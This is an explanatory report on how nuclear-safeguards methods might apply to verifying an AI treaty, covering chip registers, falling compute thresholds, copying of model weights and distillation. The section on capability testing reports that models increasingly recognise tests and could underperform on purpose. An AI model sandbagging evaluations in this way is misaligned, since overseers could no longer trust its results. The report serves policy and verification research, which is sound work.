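A remote location check accurate to twenty miles can show that a chip in Malaysia has not moved to Beijing, which is what export controls require. An AI treaty would need much more, because if China declared 132,000 chips at a site near Beijing and moved 800 of them to a secret site ten miles away, the chips' replies to the check might look the same. Inspectors would still have to visit the data center to count the chips.

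### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act would oblige the Commerce Department to make exporters of advanced AI chips either track the chips' locations or monitor inventories of them, Faisal reports. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill on 8 December 2026, and that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on the bill within days.

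The industry has disagreed about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia had not confirmed Foster's account, but its announcement two weeks later makes the account easier to believe, at least for the looser forms of tracking.

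The Chip Security Act's effect would depend on the method the Commerce Department chooses. In the version a House committee passed in March, one option was "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic visits need not be random or at short notice, so a company could bring missing chips back, or move incriminating ones out, before the auditors arrived.

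The objection is sound. Nuclear inspectors also carry out their main inventory on a schedule, but they use seals and cameras in the months between. An annual chip audit without similar monitoring would be much weaker than the nuclear procedure it resembles.

The act also applies only to chips that go abroad. Under the committee's version, the US government could end up with better records of American chips in Malaysia than of those in Texas. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced GPUs, and officials would verify the license before a chip could connect. This would be closer to the national register that the United States would need if it ever had to declare its own chips to somebody else.

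Even perfect tracking would not reveal who is using a chip. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, chairman Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In such a case, every chip is in its declared place and the inventory is correct. The defense bill addresses remote access separately, through a licensing requirement.

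### Counting centrifuges in Iran

Nuclear inspectors have some experience of counting equipment. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the IAEA monitored the production and storage of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Baker reports that it continuously watched production areas and stores of surplus machines. The agency's methods at the facilities the deal added to normal safeguards included seals, cameras, counting and numbering items, and in some places daily inspections.

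An AI chip is more like a centrifuge than a can of plutonium. Both machines have a known maximum output, so the number of machines multiplied by the time they run limits what a state can produce. The 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. Together with a cap on its uranium stockpile, this limit was meant to ensure Iran would need about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The estimate of 2.5 × 10^24 operations for the missing chips uses the same reasoning.

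Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges before the 2015 nuclear deal, all in one country and mostly at two sites. Many single data centers now hold more AI chips than that.

The precedent also shows that a gap in counting can be permanent. In February 2021, after the United States had left the deal, Iran ended the extra monitoring. The IAEA later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's centrifuges and their main parts, and could not restore it. A workshop can make centrifuges without handling any uranium, so ordinary safeguards did not fill the gap. A chip register would be just as vulnerable. If inspectors lost access to a chip plant for two years, they could later count the chips still there, but they would have to rely on the plant's own records for everything it had shipped.

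While the deal worked, the IAEA counted Iran's declared centrifuges and also measured the uranium that went into them and the enriched uranium that came out. It therefore did not have to infer from the number of machines what Iran had done with them. A chip inventory has no comparable second measurement. Inspectors could confirm that all 132,000 chips were in their racks and still not know whether the operator had used them that year to answer customers' questions or to train a prohibited model.

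## Why no fixed amount of compute matches a bomb's worth of material

Even if inspectors knew exactly how many operations a data center had performed, they would still need a figure to compare the total with, as nuclear inspectors compare a loss with the significant quantity. The IAEA has set that quantity at 8 kg for plutonium since the 1970s. Critics have long argued that a skilled designer needs less, but the dispute is over a few kilograms. No research program could make a bomb from 8 grams of plutonium possible, because the physics of a chain reaction rules it out.

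Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for AI. The compute needed for a given capability has fallen steeply for years, and counting chips does not show why.

### The same capability for less computation

Algorithmic progress means that developers need less computation over time to reach a given level of performance. It comes from better model designs and training procedures and, on a broad definition, better training data. If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C operations now will take C ÷ g^t after t years.

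Scher and colleagues put g at about 3, following Anson Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). At that rate, a capability that needs 10^25 operations today would need 10^25 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24, in two years. The 800 chips missing from the example data center, each running at 40% of 10^15 operations a second, would take about a year to do the computation needed today, but only about 40 days to do the computation needed in two years.

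| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 800 chips | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 362 days | 3,200 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 121 days | 1,070 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 40 days | 360 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 13 days | 120 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 1.5 days | 13 |

By the fifth year, the job fits on a cluster too small to be registered under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

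Progress also comes in sudden jumps that a yearly average doesn't show. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the required computation 7.2-fold, about two years' progress at once. A similar jump in weapon design would cut the significant quantity of plutonium from 8 kg to 1.1 kg.

The table holds chips constant, but they improve too. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs less than a third as many operations per second as the H100, from 2022. A register kept in H100-equivalents corrects for this, but as chips improve, the same computing power fits in fewer chips, which are easier to hide. Chips also work faster with less precise numbers, so an operation is not quite a fixed unit. The treaty draft therefore counts a training run as the higher of its half-precision equivalent and its raw number of operations.

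### How fast the requirement is falling

The newest measurement in terms of compute comes from Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

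The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so multiplying them is reasonable and gives a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. At this slower rate, a capability that needs 10^25 operations today would need 2.8 × 10^24 two years from now, and the 800 chips would take 102 days instead of 40. After five years, a 90-day run would need about 136 chips instead of 13.

This lower rate may not hold for frontier training, because the largest models in the experiment used 10^19 operations, a millionth of the amount in the example. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which would make their figure too high. But they also point out that many improvements in model design made larger training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment cannot measure.

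Evidence from the frontier itself is more recent but harder to interpret. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining results of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, used a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

**Log-perplexity = − average of ln(probability the model gave to each actual next token)**

A token is a word or part of a word. A log-perplexity of 0.7 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 50%, and a lower log-perplexity is better. OpenAI tested all 13 models on the same sample of its own code.

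METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, fitted a trend to the results. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Log-perplexity falls when developers find better methods or use more chips, so this does not mean that algorithmic progress became seven times as fast. Separating the two effects requires knowing how much computation went into each model.

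LessWrong commenter gw offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that when it succeeded, around March 2026, it applied two years of ordinary research at once, along with computing power it had not been able to use. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text and that a change in how its models split text into tokens may have distorted the older results. But it also quotes a METR employee who thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently.

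For a treaty, the cause of OpenAI's improvement matters more than its rate. A limit on training compute would have stopped the improvement if it came from using more chips, but OpenAI could have stayed within any limit if it came from better methods.

Some evidence suggests that the pace is rising more generally. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from a METR investigation that the company had probably crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Nobody has converted this acceleration into a saving in compute. But if better methods alone doubled the pace, the yearly factor of 3 would become 9, and after two years the 800 chips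 would need four and a half days.

### Capability added after pretraining

The calculation so far treats a capability as the product of one large training run, which was a fair description of AI in 2023. Since then, developers have relied much more on post-training, the further training of a finished base model. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Developers also use more compute for inference, for example by letting a model reason at length before it answers.

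Training after pretraining can make a model much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had almost equal pretraining losses (log-perplexity), yet o3's capability score was 149, against 127 for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. According to *Don't Worry About the Vase*, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all its progress in that period came from later stages of training.

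Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, likewise found that capabilities began to rise faster around the time developers scaled up reinforcement learning and inference. These two changes came too close together for Epoch to separate their effects. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, possibly because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

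The change reached companies at different times. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist finds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic's jump might therefore reflect the same shift to reinforcement learning a year later, rather than AI starting to speed up research. Either way, a change of method let developers get more from the same amount of pretraining.

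The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues tries to cover post-training by counting reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as training, and by setting a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations each. They have released the weights of many of these models, so no treaty could stop people from running them, but a treaty might stop people from greatly improving them.

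The draft leaves a gap by exempting clusters of up to sixteen H100s from registration. An exempt cluster of that size would need two years to reach the main training limit but only about ten weeks to reach the post-training limit.

Inference is even harder to limit. The computation used in a training run can be totalled when the run ends, but the owner of a finished model can use ten times as much computation on a hard question whenever it seems worthwhile. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that methods that used inference much more effectively would weaken the agreement. They judged in 2025 that the draft would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon.

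### Who can change the thresholds

Legislators and treaty drafters have expected their numbers to go out of date, and they usually give someone the power to change them.

| Threshold | What happens above it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: 10^25 operations in training | The law presumes systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object |
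| Treaty draft: 10^24 in training | Ban | The treaty's technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes |
| Treaty draft: 10^23 in post-training of older models | Ban | Same |
| Treaty draft: 10^22 in training | Advance report, and approval by US and Chinese inspectors | Same |
| Treaty draft: 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility | Same |

The EU counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data before release, but not for inference afterwards. DeepSeek-V3 took less than a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations to train, so the threshold was already missing capable models by mid-2025. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and number of users. If the threshold is outdated, the Commission may therefore learn of a powerful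 model late, but it can still act.

An outdated number in the treaty would do more damage, because the threshold separates lawful runs from banned ones. The head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it by consensus. Either government could therefore veto a change that might hurt its own companies more than the other's. At a threefold yearly gain, each year of deadlock would triple what a developer could achieve within the old limit.

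### Lowering the limits every year

The agreement could lower the limits automatically by the measured rate of decline. This would avoid yearly negotiation, but the parties would have to agree on the rate in advance. If they chose a yearly factor of 1.9 and the true figure was 3, the limit would be about ten times too loose after five years. If they overestimated the rate, they would restrict a lot of harmless computing. Neither schedule would account for another invention like the transformer.

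A bigger problem is that lowering the limit would bring in ordinary users. With a threefold yearly cut, the cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. At 2025 prices, that is a drop from about $500,000 of hardware to less than $20,000, low enough to include small companies and university groups. After four years the limit would be 0.2, roughly one high-end gaming card. Even at the slower rate, a single H100 would be over the limit within five years.

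The training thresholds would have to fall as well. If they were cut to a third each year, then after three years anyone planning a training run of 3.7 × 10^20 operations would need to report it in advance and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors. One H100 could do such a run in less than five days.

Scher and colleagues write that if algorithmic progress continues, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor these computers, and that doing so would be morally undesirable in any case. Lowering the threshold can therefore work for a few years at most before the number of people who must file declarations becomes unmanageable.

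### Testing what the model can do

Regulators could instead apply the rules to any model that passes certain capability tests, regardless of how it was trained. These tests measure something closer to the danger than compute does. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer such limits, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they use compute, which a developer can estimate in advance.

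The draft does include some testing during approved runs. Inspectors could ask for copies of the model, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. In the language of nuclear safeguards, these tests can help establish whether a declaration is correct, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it is complete, because inspectors cannot test a model they do not know exists.

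The tests are also becoming less dependable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Another project, summarized in METR's *Notes*, examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the test looked fake. A model that recognizes a test could underperform on purpose, and a developer could submit a model before its last round of post-training, so a low score is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

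Pachocki proposes log-perplexity, which is more precise. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at values of about 0.68 to 0.7, and wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

The first difficulty with using perplexity is comparing companies. According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. Several OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for, and they are probably right. Manipulation is a more serious concern. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the post, suspects that a developer could worsen a model's perplexity while losing almost no useful ability. Davidmanheim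 thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most measures, but agrees that a developer could easily worsen it on a known text. Inspectors would therefore need their own secret test text and direct access to the model before post-training.

Even an honestly reported figure would cover only part of what makes a model capable. Writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that a pretraining limit would give companies a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, despite its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. o3 would have passed a perplexity limit set at GPT-4o's level.

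### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would go further and try to stop algorithmic progress. Their draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on faster AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Any run above 10^22 operations could use only techniques from an approved list, and inspectors would check the code.

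An approved list of methods would give inspectors something definite to check, because an unfamiliar method in a declared run would suggest that someone had done banned research. If the list worked, the compute thresholds could stay where they were, and most of the difficulties above would disappear. But researchers can develop a method in small experiments below the reporting threshold, and they need not declare a large run until they are ready to break the agreement.

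Inspectors would therefore have to watch people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. They propose interviews, checks on where former AI researchers now work, embedded auditors and whistleblower protections. These measures might well expose a large secret program. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

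The ban would also have to cover much more than what most people think of as algorithms. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data saved more than three times as much computation as better model recipes. The treaty draft lists data selection and data generation among the methods used to build frontier models. But search engines and many other businesses also routinely filter large collections of text, so inspectors would have to judge the purpose of the filtering.

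Counting researchers also becomes less useful as AI systems do more of the research. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past data improvements look like ones that automated researchers could find by trial and error. A permitted model, running on registered chips, could then do the banned work. Scher and colleagues consider this kind of inference much harder to verify than training, but in August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for it to matter much. Fifteen months later, Anthropic's statement about its own threshold made that assumption hard to maintain.

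## Model weights, algorithms and know-how can be copied

Limits on training and research bind only those who have to train a model. Anyone who gets a copy of a finished model needs neither the chips for a training run nor an approved method.

### Why the books still balance

Suppose a company holds one file of model weights in January. In June an employee copies it onto a portable drive and takes the drive home. At the end of the year, the material balance equation gives:

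**Opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory = 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0**

Material accountancy detects theft by detecting a loss. If someone copies a company's model weights, the original stays in place, so inspectors find exactly what the records list. More frequent inventories or better measurements would not help, because nothing is missing.

The companies with the best closed models, which customers can use only through the company's own service or a partner's, rarely publish their size. But in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of a very large model for anyone to download. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers learned in training) and uses a 4-bit format for its weights. At four bits each, that comes to:

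**2.8 × 10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes**

Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, downloaded the model and measured 1,560.94 gigabytes in 96 files. A single two-terabyte drive would hold it, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives $90 as a 2024 price for such a drive. Transferring the model would take about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or 21 minutes at ten gigabits per second.

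Inspectors would struggle to count copies instead, because data centers routinely make new ones. Each group of chips that serves a model loads the weights into its own memory. If the example data center used all 132,000 of its chips to serve Kimi K3 in groups of 32, it would hold more than 4,000 working copies, plus backups. That number would change whenever a server restarted or demand fell overnight.

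### Algorithms and skills

Algorithms are even smaller than weights. Moonshot named the main design changes in Kimi K3 and said they made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its predecessor, Kimi K2. Another developer can read about the changes and try them. Leading companies increasingly keep such methods secret, but their researchers still know them and can take them to a new job or explain them to a friend. The company still has the method afterwards, so again nothing is missing.

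A copied algorithm is worth less than copied weights, however, because somebody still has to turn it into working code and pay for a training run. A limit on training compute therefore still applies to whoever has the algorithm.

Know-how is harder to copy than model weights or algorithms. Much of what experienced engineers know about keeping a large training run going is not written down, and others learn it by working alongside them. People are also easier to track than files, since colleagues would notice if twenty senior researchers left a company in one month.

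This advantage is shrinking, because AI models can now supply some of the skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that the Chinese company Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and research new model designs, and that another Chinese developer, Zhipu, used it to write training tasks and filter data. A company that obtained the weights of such a model could use it to do some of the work of a research staff.

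### Centrifuge drawings and bomb designs

Nuclear secrets have been copied too. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. He and a network of suppliers later sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received drawings of a nuclear warhead. Investigators later found bomb designs on computers belonging to Swiss members of the network, and nobody knows how many copies still exist.

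Safeguards still worked despite this because the drawings came without any plutonium or enriched uranium. Baker describes obtaining weapon-usable material as the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, and designing and assembling the bomb as relatively simple. Libya had to order thousands of centrifuges, and in October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for them. Libya gave up the program two months later without having produced any highly enriched uranium.

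The copying still did a lot of damage. The stolen designs helped Pakistan build its bomb, and Iran's oldest type of centrifuge descends from them. But Iran bought its first drawings in 1987 and did not enrich uranium to 60% until 2021. Politics and sabotage account for some of that delay, but Iran also had to build factories and enrichment halls, which inspectors and intelligence agencies could find.

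Nuclear technology can therefore be copied, but safeguards still work because one necessary ingredient cannot be. An AI agreement would also need to rely on a necessary ingredient that cannot be copied.

### Which ingredient to count

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes its case for chips by rating six resources on how specific their use is to large-scale AI and how much physical space they take up.

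| Resource | Specialized for large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| High-end AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Frontier researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

These ratings are judgments, but most are easy to defend. Small projects use much the same data and many of the same algorithms as large ones. Some data centers evaporate 1,800 to 2,900 liters of water per megawatt each hour, while others use electric chillers and hardly any water. Chips are the only resource that rates well on both criteria.

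The comparison covers only the inputs to AI, so it leaves out finished weights. On the same two criteria, weights would rank with algorithms because they are highly specialized and have almost no footprint. The paper also considers only uses of thousands of chips over several months, which include training a leading model and releasing it to millions of users, but not running a single copy.

### What it takes to run a copy

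Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 Nvidia H100 chips, which it rents out for $64 an hour in total, and the model was answering questions eleven minutes after the software started. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a setup guide for a popular program that runs AI models, recommends two servers of Nvidia H200s, or 16 chips. A user report on Hugging Face, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes a working installation of that size.

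The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not require anyone to register that installation. Registration starts above 16 H100-equivalents, which are measured by processing speed. An H200 is as fast as an H100 and differs mainly in its memory, so sixteen H200s count as 16 H100-equivalents. Together they have 2,256 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to hold the model, whereas sixteen H100s have 1,280, which is not. Counting chips by speed leaves out memory, which matters most for running a large model. The drafters could fix this by adding a limit on total memory, though it would have to cover more small owners.

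Training takes far more compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an earlier and less capable model from Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilization would need about 29 years to do that. A developer would need around 1,900 H100s to finish in 90 days.

So compute is a hard step in making a model but not in running one copy. The hard step in making a nuclear weapon is producing fissile material, and a second bomb needs as much of it as the first. Training a model produces a file that can be copied. Someone who steals the weights gets the product of the hard step, like a Khan customer who received the enriched uranium along with the drawings.

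The comparison does not hold when the danger depends on scale. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, and each takes about two operations, so a token takes roughly 2 × 10^11 operations. At 10% utilization, sixteen H200s would produce about 7,700 tokens a second. That might be enough to serve a few hundred simultaneous users, but not to replace the staff of a large company or run a country's surveillance system. Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more chips for serving the model efficiently. A state that wanted to use a stolen model on a national scale would still need large data centers, which inspectors could look for.

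Other harms need very little computation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. At Hyperstack's price, that would rent the 32 chips that ran Kimi K3 for less than 16 hours, and no inventory of data centers would show such an attack.

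### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can copy an open-weight model without stealing it, because its developer has published the weights. The importance of such models to an agreement depends on how far they are behind the best closed ones, and estimates of that gap vary with the test used.

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
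| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models, so open-weight models are catching up on its tests. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public benchmarks make the gap look smaller than it is. Developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on tests that anyone can download. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

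By Moonshot's own figures, how Kimi K3 compares with rival models depends on the task. It scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of very hard academic questions without tools, it scored 43.5, against 53.3 for Fable 5.

Even the largest of these gaps is under a year. If the gaps stay this short, a capability that exists today only in closed models will be available for download before most treaties could enter into force. The need for computing power doesn't delay its spread for long either. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

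Governments could agree to stop companies from publishing the weights of future models, but they have not yet done so. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models, but it reportedly does not cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

### Distillation

A developer can also copy much of a closed model's capability without access to its weights. In distillation, the developer collects answers from a stronger model and trains a weaker one to imitate them. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

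Distilling a competitor's model without permission has become a major dispute between the United States and China. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). By September, it was accusing seven Chinese developers. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot.

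Anthropic competes with these companies, so its account needs independent support. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) provides some. It names six firms, describes distillation as the "critical core" of their AI development, and says that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But the advisory gets at least one date wrong, saying that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025, when neither had been released. The claim that distillation took place on a large scale seems well supported, but it is much less certain how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from it.

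The computation involved is modest. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 useful tokens each, training a model like Kimi K3 on all of them would take:

**6 × 1.04 × 10^11 × 3.02 × 10^11 ≈ 1.9 × 10^23 operations**

That is about 3% of the estimate for training Kimi K2.5. It is nearly twice the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 for further training of existing models, so the limit would catch a campaign of this size if the training ran on monitored chips. A developer that used half as many exchanges would stay below the limit. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

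Distillation produces an inexact and usually weaker copy of the original model. But Anthropic found that a distilled model, which lacked the original's safeguards, could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges it was trained on hardly mentioned them, because general reasoning ability carried over.

A hardware declaration would be correct throughout, because the American company's chips are where it said they were and are answering customers, as it said. The developers copying its model don't need to ask the questions themselves. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude.

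Withholding a model from the public seems to help prevent distillation. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it had not made generally available. Diplomacy looks less promising for now, since China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

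### Leaks and theft

The confirmed leaks of weights so far involve older models that the developer had already shared with outsiders, and in each case the developer still had the original. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted it online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed version of one of its models.

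*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how outsiders reportedly guessed the location of a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, and gained access to it. This is the best-known recent incident, but it may not have involved theft of the model's weights. Anthropic can cut off a user's access to a model, but it cannot recall weights that someone has copied.

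No one has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading closed model's weights from its developer's own servers. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because copying weights leaves the originals in place. The company may only find out if someone notices the transfer or the copy turns up elsewhere.

### Fingerprints of weights

Since inspectors cannot balance an account of weights, they would need other evidence, such as a register of cryptographic fingerprints, or hashes. A standard hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, typically 256 bits. Any change to the file changes the number, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same number.

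A developer could register a fingerprint of each model without revealing the weights. Inspectors who later tested a model could use the fingerprint to confirm that it was the registered model and not a less dangerous substitute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a similar check for employee interviews. Staff would review the company's declarations on a supervised computer, and inspectors would take only a hash, to confirm that the company had made the same declarations elsewhere.

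A matching fingerprint shows that two files are identical, but not how many other copies exist or whether the registered model is the one answering customers. Confirming which model is answering customers requires checking what the chips are doing.

Inspectors also can't use fingerprints to find a stolen copy if the thief has altered the weights even slightly. A tiny change to one of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would produce a completely different fingerprint without noticeably changing the model's behavior. Compressing the weights, as in the Mistral leak, also changes the fingerprint. Comparing two models' weights or answers can reveal that one descends from the other, but inspectors first have to find the suspect model.

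### Security standards

An agreement could also require companies to protect their weights. The US research organization RAND published a scale of five security levels in 2024, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most determined operations of the most capable states. Inspectors could check many of the measures, such as limits on who has access to the weights and storage of the weights on isolated machines.

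Because weight files are large, limiting outgoing traffic is a useful way to slow copying. If a company limited traffic from the machines holding Kimi K3 to one megabyte a second, copying the weights out would take 18 days, long enough for someone to notice. An employee could still carry them out on a portable drive, so the company would also need searches at the door. The limit would not stop distillation either. At about four bytes a token, the Alibaba transcripts in the example would come to 1.2 terabytes, almost as much as the weights of Kimi K3, and they were sent out as ordinary answers to thousands of accounts.

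Passing a security inspection shows that theft would be difficult from then on. It cannot show that nobody copied the weights the year before.

The larger problem is that security standards protect the owner from thieves but do not check on the owner, which is the purpose of safeguards. In the nuclear system, states guard their own plutonium, and the IAEA separately checks that they have not diverted it. A government that wanted a secret copy of a model could order the company to make one, and protections against theft would not stop it.

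Encryption might narrow this gap. Some AI chips can already keep data encrypted except while they are working on it. If only registered chips held the key to a model, a copied file would be unusable on any others, and a count of chips would again be some evidence of who could run it. But the developer would have to train the model under the same protection, or it could keep an unencrypted copy. Both sides would also have to trust the chips, which is difficult when another country makes them.

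### Declaring who holds copies

The last option is closest to an Additional Protocol declaration. Each state would list the companies and data centers that hold the weights of powerful models. The list might be fairly short for closed models, since it would mainly include the developers and the cloud companies that host their models. Listing every holder of an open-weight model would be hopeless, because anyone who has downloaded the files may have a copy.

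A list of holders would also miss anyone who uses a model without having its weights. For example, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as its own model's.

Such a declaration would still have some value. Any unlisted copy would be a violation in itself, so inspectors who found one would not have to prove what its holder had done with it. An engineer asked to set up a secret copy would know that it was illegal and could report it. These risks would deter a company with hundreds of staff, but would do less to deter a small, loyal team inside an intelligence agency.

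The list would be least reliable if a state agreed to give up a model. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs before it joined the NPT in 1991. The IAEA then used years of enrichment records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the country should have, which inspectors could compare with what they found. Inspectors could watch an AI company erase every listed copy of a model, but they would have no production records from which to estimate how many copies should exist.

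## Checking what declared chips are used for

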